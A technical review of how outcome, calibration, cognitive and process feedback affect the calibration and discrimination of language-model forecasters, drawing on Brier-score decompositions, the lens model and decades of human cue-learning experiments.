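# Which kinds of feedback improve the calibration of language-model forecasters

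## Calibration, cues and the kinds of feedback

A language-model forecaster is a language model, with or without search tools, that states probabilities for events whose outcomes are not yet known. For example, a user asks whether a bill will become law by the end of the year, and the model considers the evidence it has or can find and answers with a probability such as 35%. People already use such systems to forecast economic indicators, sports, geopolitics and the results of laboratory experiments. A question is resolved once its answer is known, and the forecaster's developers can then use it as feedback.

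The simplest feedback is the bare outcome, such as whether a bill passed. Developers can also tell a forecaster which kinds of evidence predict outcomes, report its past over- or underconfidence, or grade its reasoning. These may not all improve the same thing. A forecaster that used to answer 80% and now answers 65% may be better calibrated without reading the evidence any better. It is an empirical question whether outcomes alone can also improve how a forecaster reads evidence, and whether information about the evidence works better. Meteorologists and psychologists developed most of the concepts needed to state these questions precisely, decades before anyone used language models to make forecasts.

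### From question to probability

Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, give a compact definition of the task. A question comes with a rule for resolving it and a resolution date τ. At some earlier time t the forecaster has an information set I_t, which is everything it may legitimately use. It must output

π̂ = P̂(Z = 1 | I_t), with t < τ,

where Z is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The word "legitimately" matters a good deal when researchers test a model on old questions. A search tool can return an article from after time t, or the model's training data can contain the outcome, and then a good score may reflect memory instead of forecasting.

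In the simplest setup, the model gets one prompt and gives one answer. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six Claude and Qwen models this way on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with no search and no background beyond the question. Other systems run a loop. The prompt in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) directs the model to read the question and its resolution criteria, estimate a base rate from similar past cases, and then call one tool at a time. After each call, the model updates a list of evidence, citing a source for every item and giving a reason for every change in the probability. Once the probability has settled, it submits an answer, which must lie between 0.05 and 0.95. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system in which several such agents work independently. A supervisor agent looks for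 disagreements among them and searches further to resolve them before the system produces a single probability.

In all these designs, the model takes in several pieces of partly relevant evidence and internally converts them into one number. Psychologists use the word "cue" for a piece of evidence that is imperfectly related to the outcome. For the bill, the cues might be the committee chair's support, the number of co-sponsors from the other party and the amount of press coverage. Each cue has a validity, which is how strongly it is related to the outcome, and a weight, which is how strongly the forecaster's judgments depend on it.

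Some designs make the weights explicit. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), the model is prompted to give a base probability and then an odds multiplier for each further factor. If the base probability for the bill is 20%, the odds are 1 to 4, and a multiplier of 3 for the chair's support raises them to 3 to 4, or about 43%. In *LEAP* (2026), the model examines each item of evidence in isolation and reports what that item implies about the answer. A fixed formula then combines these reports with a prior.

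For a model that offers no such breakdown, researchers can add the evidence piece by piece and watch the stated probability move. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, did this with biological hypotheses, showing models up to 16 experimental results in sequence. They define the weight of evidence of the k-th result as

w_k = logit(p_k) − logit(p_{k−1}), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)).

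This is the logarithm of the odds multiplier. They report it in decibans, ten times the base-10 logarithm, so the multiplier of 3 above is about 4.8 decibans.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. It has good discrimination when it gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A forecaster can have either property without the other. For example, if 30% of a set of bills pass, a forecaster that answers 30% for every bill is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

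Igoe and colleagues found the opposite combination in two frontier models of 2026, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5. Both models ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well. The chance that a randomly chosen true hypothesis got a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one (the AUROC) was 0.737 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 0.752 for Claude Opus 5, where guessing gives 0.5. But their probabilities were systematically too low for a benchmark in which half of the hypotheses are true, and neither model's overall accuracy was significantly better than that of always answering 50%.

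Overall accuracy here means the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

B = (1/N) Σ (p_i − o_i)²

Zero is perfect, lower is better, and a constant 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens.

Suppose a forecaster answers 80% on half of its questions and 20% on the rest. The events it puts at 80% happen 65% of the time, and those it puts at 20% happen 35% of the time, so its answers lean the right way but are too extreme. On an 80% question, the squared error is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, so the average is 0.65 × 0.04 + 0.35 × 0.64 = 0.25. By symmetry, the average is the same on the 20% questions. The forecaster therefore scores 0.25, the same as if it had answered 50% to every question, even though its answers carry information.

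The meteorologist Allan Murphy worked out where the information goes, in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Group the forecasts by their stated value P_k. Let n_k be the number of forecasts in a group, f_k the frequency with which the events in that group happened, and ō the frequency over all questions. Then

B = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (n_k/N) · (P_k − f_k)²

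resolution = Σ (n_k/N) · (f_k − ō)²

uncertainty = ō · (1 − ō)

Despite its name, reliability measures miscalibration, so higher values are worse. Resolution, a form of discrimination, measures how far the outcome frequencies in the forecaster's groups differ from the overall frequency, and it lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), a study of human judgment in which people had to tell blast cells from other cells, kept the share of blast cells at 50% throughout, so uncertainty was constant and only reliability and resolution could change.

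For the forecaster above, reliability is 0.15² = 0.0225, resolution is also 0.15² = 0.0225, and uncertainty is 0.25. Its overconfidence raises the Brier score by exactly as much as its information lowers it, leaving a score of 0.25. Recalibrating it by replacing every 80% with 65% and every 20% with 35% reduces the reliability term to zero and the Brier score to 0.2275. Siegert showed in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that the reliability term is, in general, the amount by which a forecaster's score would fall if each stated probability were replaced with the observed frequency of the events given that probability.

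Recalibration cannot lower this forecaster's Brier score below 0.2275. To improve further, the forecaster has to sort the questions better. If the events it put at 80% happened 80% of the time and those it put at 20% happened 20% of the time, resolution would rise to 0.3² = 0.09 and the Brier score would fall to 0.16. Shrinking the original forecasts to match what the forecaster can currently tell from the evidence lowers the score by 0.0225, while reading the evidence well enough to justify those forecasts would lower it by 0.09. Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, point out that a statistical correction can in principle always enforce reliability but cannot improve resolution. The correction requires a set of resolved questions from which to estimate the frequencies.

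Li and colleagues split Claude Opus's Brier score into its components, using questions that resolved after the model's training data ended. The score was 0.193, with a reliability of 0.012, a resolution of 0.034 and an uncertainty of 0.215. Perfect recalibration would have lowered it to 0.181, and any further improvement would have required better resolution. It is unclear how much further improvement was possible, because some events are close to unpredictable and Li and colleagues did not compare the model with market prices or expert forecasters. The Claude models they tested date from 2025 and had no search tool, so the figures are better as an illustration of the method than as a guide to what the best forecasters can do now.

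Papers on language models often report the expected calibration error (ECE) instead of the reliability term. ECE is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency across bins of forecasts, weighted by bin size. It is 0.15 for the overconfident forecaster and 0 after recalibration. It is also 0 for the forecaster that always answers 50% on these questions, so a low ECE on its own is weak evidence of skill. When a forecaster uses many different probabilities, the analyst has to choose how to bin them, and the result depends on that choice. Siegert notes that, for Murphy's terms, the observed frequencies become unusable when there are nearly as many bins as forecasts, and the terms no longer add up exactly to the Brier score when the bins are coarse. Igoe and colleagues avoid binning by using a smoothed variant of ECE.

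The Brier score has another property that matters once a score serves as feedback. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the probability it believes. If the belief is q and the report is p, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest at p = q. The plain absolute error looks just as reasonable and fails this test. A forecaster that believes 65% has an expected absolute error of 0.455 if it reports 65% and only 0.35 if it reports 100%, so exaggeration pays. The logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, is proper, and it is much harsher than the Brier score on confident mistakes. Bröcker, in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), proved that every proper score splits into reliability and resolution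 terms much as Murphy's does. Properness is a fairly modest guarantee, though. It makes the honest report the best one for a given belief, and the belief itself can still be poor.

### The lens model

Low resolution in Murphy's sense is a sign that a forecaster does not separate the questions well, but it does not show which evidence led to the errors. Psychologists use the lens model to study this. Egon Brunswik developed the model for visual perception from an analogy by his colleague Fritz Heider, and Kenneth Hammond applied it to clinical judgment in 1955 (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025, *Brunswik's Lens Model*). The model places cues between the outcome and the judgment, like a lens. Lines from the cues to the outcome represent cue validities, and lines from the cues to the judgment represent cue weights. A weather forecaster, for example, has to judge tomorrow's weather from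 cues such as today's temperature and rainfall. Each cue is fallible, and the cues are usually correlated with each other.

In an early example, Hammond had ten clinical psychologists estimate the IQ of 78 patients from four cues in their Rorschach tests. The median correlation between estimated and measured IQ was 0.47. A statistical model using the same cues reached 0.479, according to *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018), so the typical clinician was already close to the best those cues allowed. When the clinicians also saw a record of what the patients had said, the median rose to 0.64. The added information improved the typical clinician's estimates more than better use of the original cues could have, although some clinicians relied on invalid cues or neglected valid ones.

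To put numbers on the picture, researchers fit two regressions on the same cues X_j. In the notation of Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, these are

Y_e = Σ β_{e,j} X_j + ε_e (the outcome)

Y_s = Σ β_{s,j} X_j + ε_s (the judgment)

The β_e are the weights that the cues have in the world, the β_s are the forecaster's weights, and each ε is what the linear model leaves over. The lens model equation, in the form that Ledyard Tucker gave it in 1964, then reads

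r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

- r_a is achievement, the correlation between judgments and outcomes.
- R_e is the predictability of the world: how well the best linear combination of the cues predicts the outcome.
- R_s is consistency: how closely the forecaster's judgments follow its own linear policy.
- G is knowledge, or matching: the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It is 1 when the forecaster's weights stand in the right proportions to one another.
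- C is the correlation between the two leftovers. It picks up valid nonlinear patterns, or cues that the forecaster used and the analyst left out.

The equation is an algebraic identity and requires no psychological assumptions. The judgment and the outcome can each be split into a part that is linear in the cues and a residual uncorrelated with them, so their covariance is the covariance of the linear parts plus the covariance of the residuals.

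If R_e = 0.8, R_s = 0.7, G = 0.9 and C = 0, achievement is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50. The forecaster can improve on this in two different ways.

| Case | G | R_e | R_s | r_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| More consistent, same weights | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Correct weights, same consistency | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Both | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

With C at zero, no forecaster's achievement can exceed 0.8 with these cues. In this case the larger gain comes from consistency, which requires no new knowledge about the world. A language model that gives 30% on one run and 50% on the next, for the same question and evidence, has a low R_s, and averaging over several runs would raise it without changing the cue weights. In an experiment on feedback, a rise in achievement therefore does not show that the forecaster has learned better cue weights unless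 G and R_s are measured separately.

People seem to lose a fair amount to inconsistency. Karelaia and Hogarth collected 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers and found an average achievement of 0.55, with G at 0.81, R_s at 0.80, R_e at 0.79 and C at only 0.05. They also computed G·R_e, the achievement that would result if each judge's own regression replaced the judge and applied the same weights without wavering. It averaged 0.64. (A fair test of such a replacement needs fresh cases, as they say themselves.)

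Applying all this to language models is complicated. Someone has to code the cues, and a model that reads news articles may respond to features that nobody coded, which lowers R_s or shows up in C. G can also overstate how well a forecaster weights the cues. Dhami and Mumpower note that when cues are highly correlated, judges can reach a high G with weights that do not match the validities, because one cue can substitute for another. The mismatched weights cause errors later, when the cues are no longer correlated.

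Researchers can also inspect a model's internal states, which they cannot do with a human judge. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions whether a person or an AI had written various German texts, and compared the answers with linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's activations. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not and often ranked the texts in the wrong order. Laubrock therefore divides the judge's side into two lenses, one for encoding the cues and one for turning them into an answer. The task was not forecasting, but the result suggests that a forecaster that neglects a cue may still represent it internally.

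### Correct weights without calibration, and the reverse

Achievement in the lens model is a correlation, and linear bias does not change a correlation, as EUMeTrain's *Correlation coefficient* explains for weather forecasts. Adding ten points to every forecast, or halving its distance from 50%, leaves r_a unchanged. In the earlier example, recalibration lowers the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.2275 but leaves the correlation between forecasts and outcomes at 0.30.

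Murphy and Epstein, in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, made the connection exact. Define skill as the share of the base-rate forecaster's error that a forecaster removes, 1 − B/uncertainty. When the base rate comes from the same questions, their decomposition reduces to

skill = r² − (r − s_p/s_o)² − ((p̄ − ō)/s_o)²

Here r is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, s_p and s_o are their standard deviations, and p̄ and ō are their means. The second term is conditional bias, the penalty for forecasts that spread too widely or too narrowly given their correlation with outcomes. The third is unconditional bias, the penalty for forecasts that are too high or too low on average. For the overconfident forecaster, r² is 0.09, the spread ratio s_p/s_o is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and the conditional bias is (0.3 − 0.6)² = 0.09, which leaves a skill of zero. Recalibration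 halves the spread, which removes the conditional bias and raises the skill to 0.09. Murphy and Epstein therefore call the squared correlation a measure of potential skill. Stewart and Lusk (1994), in *7 Components of Judgmental Forecasting Skill*, combined this decomposition with the lens model. Cue weights affect one of their seven components, the match between environment and forecaster, while calibration is captured by the two biases.

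The same point is perhaps easier to see in log-odds. Suppose a forecaster's policy for bills is

logit(p) = a + b · (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃),

with x₁ for the chair's support, x₂ for co-sponsors and x₃ for press coverage. A standard recalibration adjusts a and b. If every weight is twice what it should be, the forecaster is overconfident and halving b cures it completely, so that particular weighting error really is a calibration error. If the forecaster gives press coverage more weight than the chair's support, no choice of a and b will help, because the ratio of the weights stays the same.

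A forecaster can also weight cues badly and still have excellent calibration, in which case a report on its calibration would show nothing to correct. For example, a forecaster might look only at press coverage to predict which bills pass, in a set where half do. If bills with heavy coverage pass 55% of the time and the others 45%, and the forecaster gives those probabilities, its ECE is zero and its Brier score is 0.2475. If the chair's support separates the same bills into groups that pass 80% and 20% of the time, a forecaster that used that cue instead would get a better Brier score of 0.16.

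The models that Igoe and colleagues studied showed both kinds of error. Rescaling the frontier models' probabilities after the fact corrected most of their miscalibration but necessarily left their ranking of the hypotheses unchanged. Compared with expert biologists' ranking of the evidence by relevance, all the models also gave too little weight to results from other drugs with the same mechanism of action, and the models without special training gave too much to genome-wide summaries that bear only indirectly on the hypothesis.

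### Kinds of feedback

The vocabulary for feedback comes from experiments on cue learning. In a typical experiment, a person sees the values of a few cues, predicts a number or a category, and repeats this over many trials (Holzworth, 1999, *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies*). The experimenter can give feedback after each trial or after a block of trials.

Outcome feedback consists only of the result of each case. For example, a forecaster gives a bill a 35% chance of passing and then learns that it passed. This is little evidence that the forecaster weighted the cues badly, because a bill with a true chance of 35% passes about one time in three. To learn anything about how well it weights the cues, the forecaster has to compare many cases and work out which cues went with which results. People often fail at this when they receive only outcomes.

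Cognitive feedback is information about relations rather than single results. Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992) divide it into the three kinds named in their title, *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*. Task information describes how the cues relate to the outcome. For example, someone forecasting whether bills will pass might be told that bills with the chair's support passed 40% of the time and bills without it 5%, and that press coverage made almost no difference. (The figures in these examples are invented.) This information is directly relevant to G in the lens model, because it supplies the weights that the forecaster would otherwise have to infer.

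Cognitive information describes how the cues relate to the forecaster's own judgments. For example, the forecaster could be told that its probabilities were on average 15 points higher for bills with heavy press coverage and only 5 points higher for bills with the chair's support. This may be new information to the forecaster, but it doesn't show whether 15 points is too many.

Functional validity information describes how the judgments relate to the outcomes, such as a correlation of 0.3 between the forecaster's probabilities and the results of the last 200 bills. Dhami and Mumpower also count G and C as functional validity information. The correlation alone measures how well the forecaster is doing but does not indicate what to change.

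Authors use these terms differently. Karelaia and Hogarth use "cognitive feedback" only for information about the judge's own policy, which they also call "process feedback", and treat task information as a separate category. In this report, cognitive feedback covers all three parts, and process feedback has a different meaning, defined below.

Calibration feedback summarizes how stated probabilities compared with observed frequencies. For example, a forecaster might learn that of the 40 bills it gave about an 80% chance of passing, 26 (65%) passed. Strictly, this is a kind of functional validity information, because it relates judgments to outcomes. It deserves its own name because functional validity is usually measured by a correlation, which would not show the overconfidence. The natural response is to move 80% down towards 65%, which a forecaster can do without reconsidering any cues.

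Process feedback is a grade for the forecaster's reasoning, regardless of the outcome. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) includes a detailed rubric that gives searching, checking sources and forming the probability a weight of 0.2 each. The grader checks whether the agent stopped searching once the evidence became repetitive, whether its sources concerned the right entity and time window, and whether it kept observed facts apart from its own inferences. The agent should also rank the options according to the balance of the evidence it cites, and base its probabilities on an anchor such as a base rate or a market price. A forecaster that gave the bill 35% after checking the chair's position and the record of similar bills could get a high grade the same day, months before the vote.

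## Outcome feedback against cue-validity feedback in experiments with people

Psychologists have compared outcome feedback with information about cues since the 1960s, mostly in cue-learning experiments like those described above, which they call multiple-cue probability learning when there are several cues. Holzworth's search for work on cue learning, which ended in 1999, found 315 references. On the whole, people improved more when they learned how the cues relate to the outcome than when they saw only outcomes. But information about the cues did not help in an experiment with 972 participants, and people learned a good deal from outcomes alone in several others.

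### One experiment, trial by trial

*The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning* (Castellan, 1972) reports an experiment in which students predicted whether a left or right arrow would follow a figure on a screen. The figure was a square or a triangle made up of vertical or horizontal bars. Students had three seconds to make each prediction. The arrow then appeared for two seconds, together with the figure and the student's prediction, and the screen went blank for a fifth of a second before the next trial. The 300 trials took about 26 minutes.

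The cues were the figure's shape and the direction of its bars. In one of Castellan's two tasks, one cue was useless and the other had a validity of 0.64. A given arrow followed one value of the useful cue 83% of the time and the other value 19% of the time. A student who always chose the likelier arrow would be right on about 82% of trials, which is the best any strategy could be expected to do. Castellan warned students in the instructions that it was virtually impossible to be right every time.

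Students who received only outcomes got 61% right in the first hundred trials, 71% in the second hundred and 74% in the third, still short of 82%. A student who predicted each arrow as often as it followed a given cue value, which is called probability matching, would have scored about 70%.

Tasks like this one, where cues and outcomes fall into categories, are called "nonmetric". In a metric task, both are quantities, and the participant estimates a number. For decades, experiments with the two kinds of task gave conflicting results about feedback.

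### Outcomes or information about the cues

Todd and Hammond (1965) asked 72 students to estimate a number for each of a series of cards from three cues: the size of a circle, the position of a chord inside it and the position of a pointer on its edge. One group received outcome feedback, which was the correct number on the back of the card. A second group received what Todd and Hammond called lens-model feedback, which let students compare how strongly their estimates depended on each cue with how valid that cue was. A third group received both. According to Holzworth, lens-model feedback helped students more than outcome feedback did, and students who received both did no better than those who received lens-model feedback alone.

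Hammond, Summers and Deane (1973) gave 30 students either the outcome after every trial, information about the properties of the task, or both. According to Holzworth's summary, outcome feedback was unnecessary for improvement and even hindered it, so students did worse with both than with task information alone. The paper's title, *Negative effects of outcome-feedback in multiple-cue probability learning*, is unqualified, although the experiment had only about ten students per condition. Karelaia and Hogarth cite it more cautiously, as evidence that outcome feedback may deter learning under uncertainty.

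Two other experiments used material closer to professional judgment, and Holzworth summarizes both. Newton (1965) asked participants to predict students' grade averages from four cues, without showing them any outcomes. Participants in five conditions learned how well their predictions correlated with the grades, and some also learned the cue validities, their own cue weights, or both. Accuracy improved significantly in the three conditions that included the validities. Nystedt and Magnusson (1973) had 12 experienced students judge the academic achievement of 30 others from five test results. They predicted achievement substantially better when they knew the tests' validities. Information about their own weights and past accuracy did not improve their predictions further.

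### Which part of cognitive feedback works

The lens-model feedback in Todd and Hammond's experiment covered both how the cues relate to the outcome and how they relate to the student's own estimates, so its success does not show which of the two mattered. Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor reviewed the literature with this question in mind in 1989 and concluded that task information, which covers how the cues relate to the outcome, seemed to produce the improvement.

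Balzer and colleagues tested the conclusion directly in 1992. They asked 133 students to predict how many games major league baseball teams had won. A week later, before repeating the task, the students received task information only, cognitive information only (a description of their own cue weights), both, both plus functional validity information, or no feedback. All three groups that received task information did significantly better than the group without feedback, but the group that received only cognitive information did not. Adding cognitive information to task information, with or without functional validity information, brought no further gain.

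The students rated the kinds of feedback as about equally understandable and helpful, including the kind that had no measurable effect.

Balzer, Hammer and colleagues (1994), in *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance*, repeated the experiment with 323 students and again found that task information was necessary for improvement. It made little difference whether students saw the feedback as numbers or graphs, or how much the feedback elaborated on the information.

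Feedback that describes people's own weights doesn't show them which weights they should use, and they may already know their own. Brehmer and Qvarnström (1973) gave 60 students a fictitious medical diagnosis task. Holzworth reports that the students could not infer the best weights from experience but could describe the weights they were using, and that their descriptions corresponded closely to the correlations between the cues and their judgments.

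The 1992 baseball experiment had no group that received outcome feedback, so its results show that task information is better than no feedback, but not whether it is better than outcome feedback. The experiment also had no group that received only functional validity information.

### Estimates from many experiments

Karelaia and Hogarth compared the kinds of feedback across the learning experiments in their meta-analysis. For each task, they calculated the change in the lens-model measures from the first block of trials to the last. They measured improvement by achievement, r_a, and by G·R_s, the product of matching and consistency, which estimates how well a person performs apart from the noise in the task.

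| Feedback | Starting G·R_s | Gain in G·R_s | Starting r_a | Gain in r_a | Average trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 77 |
| Outcomes | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 115 |
| Own cue weights | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 74 |
| Task information | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 105 |

These figures come from the 2007 working version, which covered 259 tasks. In the version published in 2008, which covers 249 tasks from 86 papers, Karelaia and Hogarth also conclude that information about the task is the most effective form of feedback.

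The raw gains are hard to interpret. People who received outcomes seem to have improved less than people who received no feedback, but the no-feedback group covers only ten tasks and started lower, so it had more room to improve. People who received task information had started lower still. After controlling for starting level, number of cues and other task features, Karelaia and Hogarth found that task information was associated with an extra gain of 0.08 to 0.12 in G·R_s. They found no reliable effect of outcome feedback or of information about one's own weights.

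Task information had a significant effect on G·R_s in all three regressions, but no significant effect on the gain in achievement, the measure closest to accuracy. The two measures cover slightly different sets of tasks, and the sample may be too small to detect an effect on achievement. Comparisons across experiments are also fragile in general. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier meta-analyses did not properly correct for measurement error and similar artifacts, and so may have reached mistaken conclusions about what makes judgment better or worse. The experiments that randomly assigned people to different kinds of feedback are therefore better evidence for task information than the table is.

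### Why outcomes teach people so little

One reason is that outcomes are noisy. Hogarth and colleagues (1991), in *Learning from Feedback*, note that researchers had long recognized outcome feedback as ambiguous and even misleading. As a rough calculation, suppose a task has two uncorrelated cues with validities of 0.4 and 0.6, and a learner estimates both from n trials. The standard error of the difference between the two estimates is about 1.1/√n, so even with a perfect record, the learner would need about 120 trials before a difference of 0.2 was twice its standard error. The average learning task in the meta-analysis had 103 trials, and the participants had to rely on memory.

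Uhl (1966) had participants learn a task with three cues over 360 trials. The share of the variation in the outcome that the cues could explain ranged from all of it to none. According to Holzworth, performance rose steadily with this share, and Uhl concluded that learning suffers seriously whenever the cues do not fully determine the outcome.

But noise cannot be the whole explanation. Adelman (1981) found that people reached higher achievement with cognitive feedback than with outcome feedback even when the cues predicted the outcome perfectly, as long as the task's subject matter gave no hint about how the cues worked. Noise alone would also make outcomes uninformative, whereas Hammond, Summers and Deane found them harmful, so the explanation has to include what people do with the outcomes.

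Berndt Brehmer proposed such an explanation in a 1980 paper, *In one word: Not from experience*. In his account, people expect a deterministic rule, so when the rule they are trying fails on some trials, they drop it for another. In a noisy task even the best rule fails on some trials, so they may drop that one too. After enough failures, they may conclude that no rule exists, when the rule is in fact statistical.

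Brehmer's experiments show that people test rules in a fairly fixed order. In five experiments from 1974 with 140 participants, which Holzworth summarizes, the hypothesis that came to mind most easily was that the outcome rises in a straight line with the cue. A falling straight line came to mind less easily, and a U-shaped relationship came to mind least easily of the four relationships Brehmer studied. People learned a task faster when the hypothesis that was true in it came to mind more easily, and their verbal reports showed that they tried the hypotheses in the predicted order.

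A mistaken belief in deterministic rules does not seem to be people's only problem with probabilistic tasks. In four single-cue experiments reported in *Task information and performance in probabilistic inference tasks* (Brehmer and Kuylenstierna, 1978), participants who were told that the task was probabilistic did not adopt statistical strategies, and instructions to use such strategies did not improve their performance. Brehmer and Kuylenstierna concluded that people lack the mental capacity to carry out a statistical strategy. An older result suggests otherwise, at least for simple prediction. Peterson and Ulehla (1965) had 21 participants generate the outcomes themselves by throwing a die, which made it unreasonable to look for patterns in the sequence. Holzworth reports that these participants chose the likelier outcome more often than 21 others who saw a prearranged sequence. People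 may be able to stop looking for patterns when they produce the random outcomes themselves, even if telling them that the task is probabilistic does little.

The remaining explanation is that outcome feedback could make people less consistent, because each surprising outcome can seem like a reason to adjust their judgments. Hammond and Summers (1972) distinguished between knowledge of a task and cognitive control, the ability to apply that knowledge in the same way each time. A person who knows the right weights can still make poor judgments by applying them inconsistently. In lens-model terms, R_s (control) falls while G (knowledge) may stay the same.

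Holzworth lists several findings that support this. Brehmer and Lindberg (1971) trained 96 high school students with a single cue and then stopped giving them outcomes. The correlation between the cue and the students' judgments went up because the judgments responded more strongly to the cue. Connolly and Miklausich (1973) added errors to the outcomes people saw, and the errors hurt performance mainly by reducing cognitive control. After a learning task, Armelius and Armelius (1973) asked 42 students to reproduce the correlations between the cues and the outcome. Their reproductions were generally close, except that students in one condition greatly overrated a useless cue. Armelius and Armelius concluded that the poor judgments in their task came mostly from failing to adjust the weights, and less from failing to learn the correlations.

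The three explanations are compatible, and none of the experiments fully isolates any one of them. Inconsistency is the best-supported explanation for why outcome feedback might do harm. It also affects how we should interpret that harm, because people who judge inconsistently when they see outcomes may have learned more about the cues than their judgments show.

### When cue validities do not help

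Castellan gave some of the 972 students feedback in addition to outcomes. A message appeared for five seconds every 20 trials in one task and every 10 in the other. Depending on the group, it showed the validities of the two cues, the student's own cue weights, both of these, or the student's percentage of correct predictions. It covered all trials so far, only the most recent ones, or both periods. Including those that saw only outcomes, there were 32 groups, averaging about 30 students each.

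The abstract states that no type of feedback enhanced performance and that every type except the percentage correct made it worse. The detailed results are milder. Here are the shares of correct predictions in the last hundred trials, with the range across the groups that received each kind of message:

| Feedback | One useful cue | Two useful cues |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | 73.6% | 71.1% |
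| Plus cue validities | 73.4–75.1% | 67.4–70.1% |
| Plus own cue weights | 72.8–75.6% | 69.9–71.0% |
| Plus both | 70.4–75.0% | 65.6–70.5% |
| Plus percentage correct | 71.3–76.9% | 69.7–72.2% |

Castellan found no systematic differences in accuracy between the types of feedback. The type of feedback did affect how often students chose each arrow for a given combination of cues, but this effect disappeared in the last hundred trials. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the messages helped little, but weaker evidence that they did lasting harm.

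The content of the messages probably explains a lot of this. A message about validities gave one weight for shape and another for direction. The instructions explained that a weight of 0 meant a useless cue and a weight of 1 meant a cue that always led to the correct prediction. A student could learn from the message that the direction of the bars mattered, but still had to learn from the outcomes whether vertical bars went with the left arrow or the right one.

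*The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* (Newell, Weston and colleagues, 2009) proposed that the conflict between metric and nonmetric tasks arises from whether people can infer the direction of each cue from the feedback. In a metric task, people can see from the sign of a cue's validity which way to move their estimate, but in a nonmetric task they get a number without a direction. Three experiments showed that feedback does help in nonmetric tasks when people can infer each cue's direction from it. Participants seemed to use the directions to add up the evidence linearly, even though the true relationship was not linear.

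Two other features of Castellan's design made the messages less helpful. In both tasks, the best strategy was to follow the more valid cue and ignore the other, so knowing the precise weights didn't help once a student knew which cue was better. The messages about recent trials were also unreliable. Over 20 trials, the sample correlation between a useless cue and the outcome typically differs from zero by about 0.22, so a useless cue could easily look useful for a while.

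Task information can also fail in metric tasks when it leaves out something essential. Castellan describes an experiment by Hammond (1971) in which the relationship between cues and outcome was essentially nonlinear. A description based on correlation coefficients did not help people, but graphs and verbal descriptions did. This is to be expected, because the correlation can be close to zero even when a cue is very informative, for example if the outcome is highest at middle values of the cue.

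Prior beliefs can also keep people from using cue-validity feedback. Miller (1971) asked 444 people, including 49 clinicians and 49 statisticians, to predict students' examination results from three cues, and told all of them the correlations. According to Holzworth, participants who saw cue labels that did not fit these correlations did worse than those whose labels fitted, except for the statisticians. People without statistical training apparently let the labels override the correlations they had been given.

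### When outcomes are enough

People can learn something about cue weights from outcomes alone. Peterson, Hammond and Summers (1965) gave 57 participants 200 trials with three cues and only outcome feedback. The best weights were 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, and the participants' average weights were 0.41, 0.33 and 0.21. They underused the best cue and overused the worst, but they weighted the cues in the right order, and the three weights were distinct after the first 40 trials. Achievement was about 0.73, against a maximum of 0.83.

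In Holzworth's figures for this experiment, the participants' judgments correlated at about 0.85 with the best possible judgments, and R_s was about 0.90. Since the first number equals G·R_s, G must have been about 0.94. These participants therefore lost about 6% of the achievable correlation to imperfect weights and about 10% to inconsistency.

In a companion experiment, 29 nurses saw 200 trials with three cues, and the most valid cue and the useless cue swapped validities halfway through. The nurses weighted the cues in the right order within the first 20 trials. Holzworth notes that after the swap, they did not do so until the third block of 20. Outcome feedback was enough for the nurses to relearn the task, but relearning took longer than the initial learning.

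In three experiments by Lagnado and colleagues (2006), reported in *Insight and strategy in multiple-cue learning*, people learned the tasks from outcomes, and their knowledge of the cues and of their own policies was fairly accurate. Earlier researchers had claimed that people could perform well without explicit knowledge of the task or insight into their own judgments, and that they relied on a variety of poor strategies. Lagnado and colleagues used new measures of both kinds of knowledge, and ran regressions over a moving window of trials to track how the weights each person gave the cues changed. A strategy that looks poor in the data for a whole session may partly reflect weights that are still changing.

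### Features of the task that matter

Karelaia and Hogarth summarize earlier work as showing that outcome feedback helps in simple tasks, such as those with two cues, but not in complex and uncertain ones. Across the studies they collected, G averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more, while consistency hardly changed. So additional cues make it harder to find the right weights, which is the difficulty that task information addresses. Holzworth summarizes another nonmetric experiment by Castellan, with 595 students, in which irrelevant cues lowered performance. The effect shrank over 400 trials but did not disappear.

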